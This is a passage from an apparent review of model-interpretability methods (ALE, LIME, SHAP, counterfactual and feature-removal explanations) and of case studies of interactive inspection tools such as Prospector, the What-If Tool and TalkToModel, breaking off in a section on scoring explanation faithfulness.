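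Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve as a forecast of what would happen to one case if the feature's value moved across its whole range. In the height example, the left end of the curve describes changes among small children and the right end describes changes among tall adults, so the whole curve doesn't describe any one person.

ALE does not solve the problem of averaging either. If *f* = *x*₁ × *x*₂ and *x*₂ is equally often +1 and −1 at every value of *x*₁, the positive and negative differences cancel within each bin, and the ALE curve is as flat as the partial dependence curve. When the two features are correlated, the two curves for such a model can differ. Apley works out a case in which the ALE curve is a parabola and the partial dependence curve is flat, and concludes that it is unclear which is more meaningful. He recommends plotting the two features together when they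 interact strongly.

### Surrogate models and LIME

Charting each feature becomes impractical when a model has thousands of them, as text classifiers usually do. Another approach is to train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box. To build a global surrogate, which covers all inputs, the analyst runs every training record through the black box and trains a decision tree to predict its outputs instead of the true outcomes. This takes one query per record and produces a tree the user can read.

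Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, tried using decision trees to imitate models that detect adult content on web pages so that advertisers can avoid those pages. The models used 73,730 words as features, and no small tree imitated them well. A tree with 327 nodes was too large for most people to read, and it still disagreed with the classifier on 13% of pages. The models themselves misclassified only 4% to 7% of test pages.

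*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method that fits a surrogate model near one case at a time. A complicated model may be almost linear among inputs that closely resemble a given case, just as a curved surface can look flat from close up.

To explain how a model classified an email, LIME creates thousands of copies with randomly chosen words deleted, and submits each copy to the model. It represents each copy as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every word that remains. Then it fits a linear model to predict the black box's scores from these rows, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The user sees the few words with the largest coefficients, some in favour of the predicted class and some against it.

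The formal objective is to choose, from a family *G* of simple models, the surrogate *g* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*)

The first term measures how badly *g* imitates the black box near the case *x*, and Ω(*g*) is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates, the first term is

*L* = Σ πₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²)

where *z* is an altered copy, *z*′ is its row of ones and zeros, *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight declines. A copy at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of only 0.02. The user, or the software's default, therefore decides what counts as near.

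In the text experiments, the penalty was a strict limit on the number of words in the explanation. Finding the best set of words would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues selected words with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They then fitted the coefficients of the selected words.

"Why Should I Trust You?" applied its explanation method, LIME, to a classifier that separated newsgroup messages about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out messages had the same kind of headers, so the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem.

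LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. For images, it greys out patches instead of deleting words, and explaining one prediction by Google's Inception network took around ten minutes. The time per explanation does not depend on the size of the data set, but each new case needs its own set of queries.

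A table of numbers, such as blood pressure and age, has no obvious equivalent to deleting words. For such data, according to Britton, LIME draws random points from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the mean of the data set. Many of those points may be far from the patient in question, so the explanation depends heavily on how LIME weights them.

A linear surrogate can fail even close to the case if the model is highly nonlinear there. The choice of ones and zeros can also rule out a correct explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no list of patches can explain because the tone is a property of the whole image. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate matches the model on the sampled copies and reporting the result to the user.

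Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same case use different copies and may produce different lists. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this because of the weighting, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats sampling as one of several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A user can check a particular case by running LIME several times with new random copies.

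### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's coefficients need not add up to the model's prediction. A person who wants to know why a patient's predicted risk is 0.9 when the average is 0.2 may prefer a method that accounts for the whole difference. The Shapley value does this. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. In an explanation, the features are the players and the difference of 0.7 is the payoff.

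Suppose the average predicted risk is 0.2 when no features are known. Knowing only the patient's glucose raises the expected predicted risk to 0.5, knowing only the BMI raises it to 0.4, and knowing both raises it to 0.9. Glucose adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 if it comes first and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if it comes after BMI, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. BMI adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes after glucose, so its value is 0.3. The two values sum to 0.7, the difference between this patient's predicted risk of 0.9 and the average of 0.2.

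With more features, the calculation averages over every order in which they could arrive. For feature *i* in the full set *F*, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every set *S* of features that excludes *i*. Here |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *v*(*S*) is the expected score when only those features are known. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. If the model has only two features, the fraction is always one half.

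*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases the SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) method on this formula. The user sees the average prediction and a positive or negative number for each feature. Adding these numbers to the average gives the prediction for the patient.

"A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" proves that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only the Shapley values have three properties. First, the numbers sum to the prediction. Second, a feature that is missing from the case gets zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its number does not fall. LIME also adds up one number per feature, but with its usual weights it can violate the first or third property.

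The theorem applies only after someone has defined what it means for a feature to be unknown. Most models cannot score a record with blanks, so the software must fill them in. Lundberg and Lee define *v*(*S*) as the model's average output over cases that share the patient's known values. Because this average is difficult to estimate, software often assumes that the features are independent and fills the gaps with values from other records. For instance, it keeps the patient's glucose, takes the remaining features from one record after another, and averages the scores. This is the same calculation as partial dependence at the patient's glucose level, so it can involve the same impossible cases. Two programs that fill the gaps differently can assign different Shapley values to the same prediction.

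For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. If each unit of glucose adds 0.002 to the score and the average level is 120, glucose has a Shapley value of 0.08 for a patient with a level of 160 and zero for a patient with a level of 120. The model gives glucose the same weight for both patients, so a Shapley value of zero can mean that the patient is average on that feature rather than that the model ignores it.

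The numbers also don't show interactions between features. In the worked example, glucose alone adds 0.3 and BMI alone adds 0.2. When both are known, they add 0.7, and the formula splits the extra 0.2 equally between them. A model in which glucose always added 0.4 and BMI always added 0.3 would produce the same explanation for this patient but different predictions for others.

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of features grows, because *M* features have 2ᴹ subsets. The diabetes forest's seven features have 128 subsets, and filling the gaps from all 332 records would take about 42,000 queries for a single patient. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact problem is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case of it efficiently.

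Kernel SHAP, one of the approximations that Lundberg and Lee propose, works for any model. It scores a sample of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values. For a subset of size *s*, the weight is

(*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, *s*) × *s* × (*M* − *s*)]

where C(*M*, *s*) is the number of subsets of that size. With seven features, a subset of one or six has ten times the weight of a subset of three or four, because the clearest evidence about a feature comes from adding it to almost nothing or removing it from an almost complete record. Tree SHAP is a version for models made of trees. It uses knowledge of the trees themselves, so it is unavailable to someone who can only submit cases and read scores.

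### Counterfactual explanations

A rejected loan applicant cannot learn from a list of contributions what would have led to a different decision. The simplest way to find out is to change the inputs by hand. Perer gives the example of a patient with a BMI of 22, a glucose level of 160 and a predicted risk of 0.95. Lowering the BMI to 20 and the glucose to 140 reduces the predicted risk to 0.45. Each attempt takes one query, but a person who tries changes at random may miss a smaller change that would have been enough.

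Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed having a computer search for small changes to a model's input that produce a chosen result. In their example, a bank tells an applicant with an income of £30,000 that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. Wachter et al. intended such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it or obtain a better one later, without the bank having to disclose how its model works.

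The search looks for an altered case *x*′ that is close to the original *x* and has a score near the target *y*′. It minimises

λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term is the penalty for missing the target, and the second is the size of the change. The program finds the best *x*′ for one value of λ, then repeats the search with larger values until the score is close enough to the target. Starting from several random points reduces the risk of settling on a poor answer and can also produce more than one counterfactual.

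The result depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. Using ordinary squared distance, the program calculated that one student with a grade average of 2.7 would have an average predicted score if the grade average were 8.4, which is impossible. Grades cover a much smaller range than exam scores, so an enormous change in grades counted as a small distance.

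They recommend the following distance instead:

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x*′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, a measure of how much that feature typically varies. A change of 20 in a feature that typically varies by 20 therefore adds as much to the distance as a change of 0.5 in one that varies by 0.5. This distance also favours changing only a few features, which makes the answer easier to state. For the same student, the program now left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

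For both black students in the examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which proved that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the white students left race unchanged, even though the same network scored them. So when a counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, that is not evidence that the model ignores the feature.

Wachter and colleagues also trained a neural network on the Pima diabetes data and asked what changes would give each person a risk score of about 0.5. One woman would need an insulin level of 154.3. Another would need a glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. Like any explanation of a model, these statements describe the network and may not hold for the disease. The search assumes that each feature can change independently of the others, which may be impossible in a human body. It may also propose an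 impossible change, such as becoming younger, unless the analyst fixes age. For such reasons, Wachter and colleagues think that several varied counterfactuals are often more useful than the single closest one.

The number of queries depends on the model, the number of starting points and how long each search takes. The searches in these experiments used Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks that requires the rate at which the score changes with each input. The network's owner can calculate this directly. An outsider would have to estimate it by changing each feature slightly in turn, or use a different search method, so the bank can produce a counterfactual more easily than its customer can.

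### Removing features until the label changes

Three years earlier, Martens and Provost had developed a similar method for text. It explains a web page's classification with a set of words whose removal changes the label. The set is minimal, so removing only some of its words would leave the label unchanged. This is a counterfactual explanation in which words can only be removed.

Their search first removes each word in turn and records the new score. If no single removal changes the label, it keeps the word whose removal moved the score furthest towards the other class and tries removing each of the remaining words along with it. It keeps extending the most promising combination until the label changes or it reaches a limit. In their tests, the model wrongly classified a page with 198 distinct words as free of adult content, and removing "watch" and "bikini" changed the label. If the search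 goes directly to that pair, it needs 198 queries for the single words and 197 for the pairs, whereas trying every pair would take 19,503 queries after the first 198. For a linear model, the first explanation found is always one of the shortest possible, but for other models a shorter one may exist.

When explanations were limited to 30 words, the search found one for 84% of the test pages that a linear model had classified as adult, and for 82% with a nonlinear model. The shortest explanations averaged 15 words for the linear model and 11 for the nonlinear one. Finding the first explanation took about three seconds with the linear model and almost three minutes with the nonlinear one, mainly because each query to the nonlinear model took longer.

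Anyone can verify such an explanation by deleting the words and querying the model again, but it may be only one of many. For the linear model, the search found an average of 25 explanations per page, even though it stopped once it had at least ten. If a page contains several words that would each be enough for an adult label, the explanation has to include all of them. If the label requires two words together, removing either one is an explanation by itself, and a reader who sees only one learns half of the reason.

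Krause, Dasgupta and colleagues (2017), in *A Workflow for Visual Diagnostics of Binary Classifiers using Instance-Level Explanations*, adapted the search to patients in an emergency department. Their model used the medications a patient had received to predict whether the hospital would admit them. They let the search remove medications but not add any, because adding an unrelated drug with a strong influence could change the prediction without revealing anything about the patient.

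The team wanted an explanation for every patient, so they dropped the length limit. When no single removal changed the score, the search removed a medication at random and continued. At the end, it checked which removals had been unnecessary. If even an empty record kept the same label, the explanation listed everything the patient had received. The calculations could take several hours even for small data sets, so the team ran them in advance and stored partial results to avoid repeating queries. An analyst could then group patients with the same explanation and examine them together.

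### The question each method answers

In the table, *N* is the number of records, *K* is the number of values along the axis and *M* is the number of features. For the removal method, *M* includes only the features present in the case.

| Method | Question it answers | What the user sees | Model queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | How does the average prediction change with this feature? | One curve | *N* × *K* |
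| Individual conditional expectation | Does the feature affect different cases differently? | One curve per record | *N* × *K* |
| Accumulated local effects | What do small changes in this feature do, on average, to cases that have similar values? | One curve | 2*N* |
| Global surrogate | Which simple model behaves most like this one? | A tree or a list of rules | *N* |
| LIME | Which features matter to the model near this case? | A short list of weights | About 5,000 per case |
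| SHAP | How does each feature contribute to the gap between this prediction and the average? | One number per feature | Up to 2ᴹ subsets per case, each averaged over many records |
| Counterfactual | What small change would produce a different result? | One or more altered cases | Depends on the search |
| Minimal removal | Which features of this case are enough to change the label if removed? | A set of features | Up to *M* per step |

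## What have systems for inspecting and changing predictions shown?

Researchers have built interactive systems in which people can change a case and see how the score changes, group cases by the features behind their predictions, or ask questions about a model in ordinary language. Most of the evidence for these systems comes from case studies, in which people use a system on a real model and report what they find. Such studies can show that people are able to use these systems to find a fault in a model, but not how many people would miss the fault or whether a plain table of the data would have revealed it just as quickly.

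### Prospector

Krause, Perer and Ng designed Prospector for data scientists. According to Perer, the typical report on a predictive model only listed its top features and their weights. Such a list may rank glucose first, but it doesn't show which glucose levels raise the predicted risk, and nobody can use it to test a hypothesis.

Prospector gives each feature of a selected patient its own slider. A round handle marks the patient's value, and the colour along the slider shows the predicted risk at other values, so a user can see where the risk would rise or fall before moving the handle. When the user drags the handle, the prediction updates immediately. If some values are known to be impossible, Prospector greys them out, and if the user drags the handle onto one, it snaps back to the last possible value.

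Medical records can have too many features to check one by one, so Krause and colleagues let users sort the sliders in several ways. Users can sort by the model's own feature weights, if these are available, or by a measure of local importance that Prospector calculates from partial dependence. Sorting by "impactful changes" puts the features with the most influential changes at the top and marks a suggested new value on each slider with a white circle. For a high-risk patient, the top of the list shows which single changes would lower the predicted risk most.

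Because this ranking considers one feature at a time, it can miss changes that only work together. Suppose a model gives a high score to anyone whose glucose or BMI is high. For a patient with both, lowering only one doesn't change the score, so the ranking would suggest neither change, even though lowering both would reduce the score. The patient's doctor could still discover this by dragging both handles. *FINCH* (2025) introduces a system that shows how several features act together near a single case, and mentions the lack of this function as a limitation of Prospector.

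Prospector also draws partial dependence curves for a whole data set, with a histogram of the feature's values below each curve. In one model, the analysts expected the predicted risk to rise with glucose, but the curve had a valley at the average glucose level. The histogram showed that most patients had exactly that value. Many of them had no glucose result, so the software had filled in the mean. An average value was therefore a poor guide to a patient's real glucose level, and the model had learned to assign it a low risk. Patients whose glucose really was average could get a misleading score.

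Chen and colleagues later found the same kind of fault by reading an additive model, and left open whether other interpretation methods would reveal it. The Prospector example shows that a post-hoc curve can. The curve alone would have shown only that something was odd. The analysts needed the histogram and some knowledge of how the data had been prepared before they could explain it.

Krause and colleagues evaluated Prospector only through the diabetes case study. Perer says the study covered five data scientists, four months and 4,000 patients, and describes its results as stories of insights that came from the visualisations. Four months of real work is a more realistic test than an hour in a laboratory. But no second team worked on the same models without Prospector, so it is unclear how much the results were due to the system and how much to five people spending four months on the problem.

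### Class Signatures

The other system in the 2016 workshop paper, Class Signatures, is for data in which every feature is either present or absent, such as whether a patient received a particular drug. Krause and colleagues describe four steps:

1. Model: train a classifier to predict the outcome, for example whether a hospital admits the patient.
2. Contrast: choose one cut-off for high scores and another for low scores, and discard the patients in between, for whom the prediction is weak.
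3. Cluster: sort the high-scoring patients into groups with similar features, and do the same separately for the low-scoring patients.
4. Rank: order the drugs by how well they distinguish each group from all the others.

The user sees a column for each group and a row for each drug. A bar to the right shows the share of the group that took the drug, a bar to the left shows the share that did not, and darker shading marks the drugs that best distinguish the group. From this the user can form a rule, such as that patients who received one drug without another tend to be admitted.

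The design's weakness is that it takes only the scores from the model. The system selects the high-scoring patients and groups them by what their records have in common. If a hospital always gives drugs A and B together, both will appear in the signature even if the model uses only A.

In their 2017 paper on an emergency department, Krause and colleagues reported that their earlier method of grouping cases by prediction scores had mostly reflected the structure of the data rather than the model's decisions. They don't name the method, but it is almost certainly Class Signatures, the only grouping method in the 2016 workshop paper they cite for it. If so, one of the two systems that had served as evidence for interpreting black boxes was mainly a way of interpreting data.

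### Predicting admissions from an emergency department

The 2017 system instead groups patients who share an explanation, which consists of the medications whose removal would change the predicted label. Krause and colleagues developed it over a year with a machine-learning expert and a doctor from NYU Langone Medical Center, who both co-authored the paper.

The hospital wanted to shorten waiting times. After a doctor decides to admit an emergency patient, preparing a ward bed takes about two hours, during which the patient occupies a bed that someone else needs. If a model could predict the admission earlier, staff could start preparing the ward bed sooner. The team tried to predict admission from medication orders alone, because doctors place them before lengthy tests, which makes them the earliest recorded sign of whether a patient will be admitted.

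Their first data set covered 5,980 patients, 28% of whom were admitted, and 398 medications. They trained the models on 1,196 patients and tested them on the other 4,784. A neural network had a test AUC of 0.80, while logistic regression and a random forest both had 0.79. The team examined the neural network and noted that they could have examined the other models in the same way, with similar results.

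For each group of patients, the system shows the number of right and wrong predictions and an odds ratio, which is the odds of admission in the group divided by the odds among the other patients. If a hospital admits 40 of 100 patients in a group, their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If it admits 25% of the other patients, their odds are 0.33, so the odds ratio is 2. A ratio near 1 means that the group is about as likely to be admitted as the other patients.

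Some groups made medical sense. The model associated vancomycin, an antibiotic for infections, and furosemide, a treatment for heart failure, with admission. It associated ibuprofen with going home, probably because many patients in pain turn out to have nothing serious.

The most common explanation was sodium chloride, the salt solution in an intravenous drip, and predictions with this explanation were often wrong. Doctors use the drip to deliver other drugs, or by itself to hydrate a patient. The model predicted that patients who received only the drip would go home and that those who also received certain other drugs would be admitted. But the odds ratio for the whole group was not significantly different from 1. The doctor on the team saw no medical reason for the drip to matter much, and the team concluded that the model relied on it because these records contained nothing better.

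The model also made many errors on patients who had received diatrizoate meglumine, a contrast medium given before a scan. An order for it shows that a doctor suspected a problem, but admission depends on what the scan reveals. Another group had received only two drugs for asthma and chronic lung disease, and the hospital admitted them at the same rate as patients in general. No algorithm can distinguish patients who have identical records but different outcomes, so the team looked for more information about each patient.

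The team collected a second data set, with 154,580 patients, 1,709 medications and 15,422 diagnoses. The hospital had admitted 20% of the patients. The team used 123,664 of the 154,580 patients for testing. The table shows the test AUCs, including those for naive Bayes, a simple method that treats the features as independent.

| Model | First data set | Second data set, medications only | Second data set, with diagnoses |
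|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

Using only medications, the models did much worse on the second data set than on the first, although they had about 26 times as many patients to learn from. A histogram of the scores had a tall spike at one value, made up of 62,776 patients with no recorded medication, about half of the test set. The model predicted that all of them would go home, but 11,394 (18%) were admitted. That rate was barely below the 20% for all patients, which fits the team's suspicion that many of the records were incomplete. The first data set had no such patients. When the team removed them from the second, the best test AUC returned to 0.80.

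Adding the diagnoses raised the AUC to 0.88 for both the neural network and logistic regression. Almost all the explanations now consisted of diagnoses, such as sepsis or small bowel obstruction, and most medications had become irrelevant. The largest group, 2,619 patients, had the diagnosis "Unspecified". A former hospital policy had allowed doctors to admit patients without recording a diagnosis, so the model had learned a rule that reflected how the hospital recorded admissions.

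The team recognised this as label leakage, in which a feature reveals the outcome being predicted. Doctors decide on admission at about the time they make the final diagnosis. By then a prediction is little use, because the staff can ask the doctor. Krause and colleagues compared the model to a lookup table of admission rates by diagnosis. They considered the weaker model more useful, because it needed only medications and could make its predictions early. The staff would know which groups it predicted well, and could wait for the doctor's decision about the rest.

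The model with the higher AUC was therefore less useful. The explanations helped the team see why, but people who knew the hospital could have anticipated much of it. Before presenting the explanations that contain diagnoses, the paper acknowledges that diagnoses arrive close to the time of the decision. The people who interpreted the charts had also helped design them, so a doctor who had never met the designers might not have reached the same conclusions.

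The doctor and the machine-learning expert also noticed that the hospital had sent some patients home despite giving them drugs that suggest a serious condition. These discoveries are more about the hospital than the model, and Krause and colleagues suggest using models this way to explore data. They add that solving many of the problems they found required better data rather than a better model trained on the same records.

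### Rivelo and reviews of doctors

*Interpreting Black-Box Classifiers Using Instance-Level Visual Explanations* (Tamagnini, Krause and colleagues, 2017) presents Rivelo, a system that uses the same kind of explanation. Rivelo lists the features that appear most often in the explanations, with the number of errors associated with each. Users can select a feature and open the original texts that contain it.

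Tamagnini and colleagues demonstrated their system on Yelp reviews of doctors. A random forest predicted from 2,965 word features whether a review was positive, with an AUC of 0.875. The word "Dr." was a common reason for a positive prediction. The researchers read the reviews and found that people tended to name the doctor when they were pleased and to write "the doctor" when they were not. "Call" pointed towards a negative review, because people mentioned phoning the office when the staff had treated them badly. The forest also made errors on "not great" and sarcastic uses of "great", so the researchers suggested having the classifier detect negation.

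Even after three hours of computation, Rivelo had explanations of no more than five words for only about 77% of the test reviews. Tamagnini and colleagues say they had not validated the system with a user study. Their example shows what its designers could find with it, on a subject where any reader can judge whether an explanation makes sense.

### The What-If Tool

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a free program from Google for testing models without much coding. As in Prospector, users can edit a case and run the model again. They can also compare two models on the same cases, or one model's error rates across different groups of people.

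The tool finds counterfactuals by searching the loaded data for the most similar case that received a different prediction. A real case can't have impossible values, unlike one constructed by Wachter and colleagues' search, but it may differ from the original in many ways at once.

An example with US census data shows why users may need more than one view. A neural network predicted a low income for a person with capital gains of $3,411. Raising the gains to $20,000 increased the score for a high income from 0.34 to 0.99, yet the most similar person with a high predicted income had no capital gains. A curve for this feature explained both results by showing that the network had learned to associate small gains with a lower income than either large gains or none. A user who had only tried raising the gains might conclude that larger gains always raise the score.

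Two of the three case studies come from a large technology company. In one, a researcher examined a deployed model and found that the curve for one feature was completely flat in every case they looked at, although they had expected the feature to matter a great deal. They checked the code and found a bug that had kept the feature from reaching the model in operation, unnoticed for some time. Because the curves were flat for individual cases and not only on average, they were strong evidence that the model was not using the feature.

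In the other, an engineer compared two versions of a model that predicted a patient's next health measurement from an earlier one. The first version's predictions were almost always higher than the second's. The engineer plotted the training data and found that the code had swapped the first and last measurements, so the model had learned to predict the earlier measurement from the later one. The error figures had looked reasonable because the same code had prepared the training and test data.

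In the third case study, MIT students trained a model on Boston police records to imitate officers' decisions to search or frisk people they had stopped. The students had planned to focus on age, gender and race, but for many stops, apart from the date and time, the nearest counterfactual differed only in which officer was involved. They concluded that the officer was the most influential feature. This finding is about their model, and the officer's influence may partly reflect differences in the situations that officers encounter.

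Wexler and colleagues also collected feedback over 15 months. Four teams and eight individuals at the company tried an early version on their own models, using it in their daily work for two to three weeks. Later workshops involved five novices and more than 70 members of the public. The designers had hoped to reach journalists and activists, but found that users needed some experience of machine learning. The charts rearranged after every adjustment, which confused some users, so the designers made part of the tool less interactive. This feedback is good evidence about which features people liked and could use, but nobody measured whether users found more bugs than they would have with their usual methods.

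### Asking a model questions in words

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that replaces sliders and charts with a conversation. A user might ask how the predictions for patients over 30 would change if their BMI rose by 10. In one example, the share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rose from 53% to 70%.

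A language model translates the question into a command, such as selecting patients by age or changing their BMI. Ordinary software carries out the command and inserts the results into a prepared sentence. The language model doesn't make up the figures, but it can translate the question into the wrong command. On a set of test questions about diabetes, the best version produced exactly the intended command 77% of the time, and 51% when a question required a new combination of operations. Each reply restates which patients and changes it refers to, so a careful user may notice a mistake.

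When a user asks which features matter, the system calculates several LIME explanations and one Kernel SHAP explanation. It then makes small random changes to the features each explanation ranks highest and selects the explanation for which these changes affect the prediction most.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard of charts and menus, using boosted trees trained on the Pima diabetes data. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no experience of machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Each answered five questions with one system and five similar questions with the other, in random order. They could reply that they could not determine the answer.

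| Group and system | Questions answered | Correct among those answered | Correct among all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Machine-learning group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Machine-learning group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is the product of the other two. The median time per question was 76 seconds with TalkToModel and 159 seconds with the dashboard. Of the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future, compared with 54% of the machine-learning group. One participant in the machine-learning group preferred to look at the data directly.

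This is stronger evidence than a case study, because the same people used both systems and Slack and colleagues randomised the order. The questions tested how easily people could look things up, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, or how many people with diabetes the model had missed. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that required them to find the right tab, select a patient and sort the features. A participant could answer every question correctly without being able to predict the model's output for a new patient. If LIME had named the wrong feature, a participant who repeated its answer would still have been marked correct.

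### A dashboard for nurses, doctors and patients

In *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset*, Bhattacharya, Ooge and colleagues (2023) designed a dashboard for people who treat patients. They first showed four healthcare workers an existing display of SHAP values, which the workers found too complex and detailed. The workers wanted to see only the factors important for a patient's risk, in simple charts that they could also show to the patient.

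The resulting dashboard shows a patient's predicted risk, how that risk has changed over time, and how the patient's measurements compare with recommended ranges and with other patients. It also lists risk factors based on SHAP and recommendations based on counterfactuals. Both lists include only things a patient can change, such as waist size or physical activity. This keeps impossible changes out of the recommendations, but it also leaves age out of the risk factors, even if age accounts for much of the prediction.

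Eleven healthcare workers tried a clickable mock-up. Six could not figure out how to see what would happen if the patient's blood sugar were lower, so the designers added icons to mark the interactive charts. They then tested a working version online with 45 healthcare workers and 51 people with diabetes.

| Task | Healthcare workers correct | Patients correct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the current risk and whether it is improving | 91% | 76% |
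| Suggest ways to lower the risk | 100% | 88% |
| Explain why the predicted risk is high or low | 96% | 88% |
| Compare a patient with recommended values and other patients | 73% | 65% |

All the healthcare workers suggested suitable ways to lower the risk of diabetes, but 31% of them didn't justify their suggestions adequately, and neither did 43% of the patients. A nurse probably already knows that exercise helps prevent diabetes, and the study had no group that saw only the patients' records, so we can't tell how much the explanations contributed.

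The same problem affects the questions about why a risk was high. In the first study, all participants pointed to measurements above the recommended range. A nurse could give that answer about any sensible diabetes model without knowing how this one works. In the larger study, the healthcare workers rated the summary of the patient's data as the easiest part to understand and the most useful. That summary describes the patient and the population, and would look the same whichever model produced the score. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the explanations only in combination, so the strengths of one may have concealed the weaknesses of another.

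### Would a readable model have revealed the same faults?

Krause, Perer and Bertini argued in 2016 that people could interpret a black box without giving up its accuracy. The best evidence for this would be a task on which people learn what they need to know about a black box that clearly predicts better than any readable model. Few of the case studies involve such a task. In the emergency department, logistic regression's AUC was within about 0.01 of the neural network's on both data sets. The students' model of police searches was linear, and the diabetes dashboard explained a logistic regression. Tamagnini and colleagues wrote that more interpretable models often perform considerably worse, but they reported no such model for the Yelp reviews.

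Some of the faults would probably have been visible in a readable model. An additive model would have shown the valley at average glucose directly. In the emergency department, logistic regression with diagnoses had 17,131 features, too many to read in full, but sorting their weights would probably have shown that diagnoses dominated. The weights would not have revealed the 62,776 patients without medication, because a regression has no weight for an empty record and scores such patients using only its constant term. The histogram of scores revealed them, though counting the empty records would have worked too.

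The bug that the researcher found with the What-If Tool is the best argument for probing a model from outside. The fault was in the code that supplied the model with data. An additive model would have had a clear curve for the missing feature, and anyone reading that curve would have concluded that the feature affected the predictions. Submitting altered cases to the running system showed that it did not. Hospitals and companies therefore have a reason to test readable models this way too.

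It is well established that inspection can reveal faults that accuracy figures do not show. The swapped measurements were not apparent from those figures, and the leaking diagnoses looked like an improvement. It is much less certain how reliably inspection reveals such faults. Kaur, Nori and colleagues, who studied data scientists using additive models and SHAP, noted that there had been little evaluation of whether such tools help people understand models. The published case studies describe only the faults that people found, not those that everyone overlooked. To measure how many faults people miss, an experimenter has to know in advance what is wrong with the model and compare people who work with and without explanations. Krause, Perer and Bertini ran a controlled experiment in 2018.

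## Do the explanations describe the model correctly?

Anyone looking for faults in a model needs explanations that describe it correctly. Some explanations are certain to be correct because they only report the model's outputs. For example, an analyst might raise a patient's glucose from 120 to 160 and see the diabetes forest's score rise from 0.3 to 0.5. The analyst can confirm a counterfactual explanation in the same way, by submitting the altered case. These tests are exact, but only for the inputs tried, so they don't establish the score at a glucose level of 140 or for another patient.

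Most explanations cover more than that. A surrogate tree gives an answer for every possible patient, although the analyst built it from a limited number of scores. LIME uses about 5,000 sampled cases to describe all the cases near a patient, and a SHAP value condenses many scores into one. Such a summary may be inaccurate, and even an accurate one may lead a reader to a false conclusion.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what the model does. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this definition is incomplete. A list of important features could mean that the prediction depends on them or that they are enough to produce it, and one of these claims may be true while the other is false.

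### How researchers score faithfulness

When the explanation is itself a simple model *g*, researchers can measure how often it agrees with the black box *f* near the case being explained, *x*. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines the local loss as the share of cases *x*′ in a region around *x* for which *g*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*′). If the region contains 200 patients and the two models give different answers for 10 of them, the local loss is 5%. The loss depends on the size of the region. If the region contains only the patient in question, any *g* that gives the same answer as *f* for that patient has a loss of zero, even if it explains nothing.

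When the explanation is a list of features, researchers delete features and watch the score. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the named features)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only the named features)

where *s* is the model's score for the class it predicted. High comprehensiveness means that the score falls when the named features are gone. Low sufficiency means that the score holds up when nothing else is left.

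The two measures can rank explanations differently. For example, a filter for gambling pages might give a page a score of 0.6 if it contains "casino" or "poker" and add 0.3 if it contains "bonus". A page with all three words scores 0.9. The table compares two explanations that each name one word.

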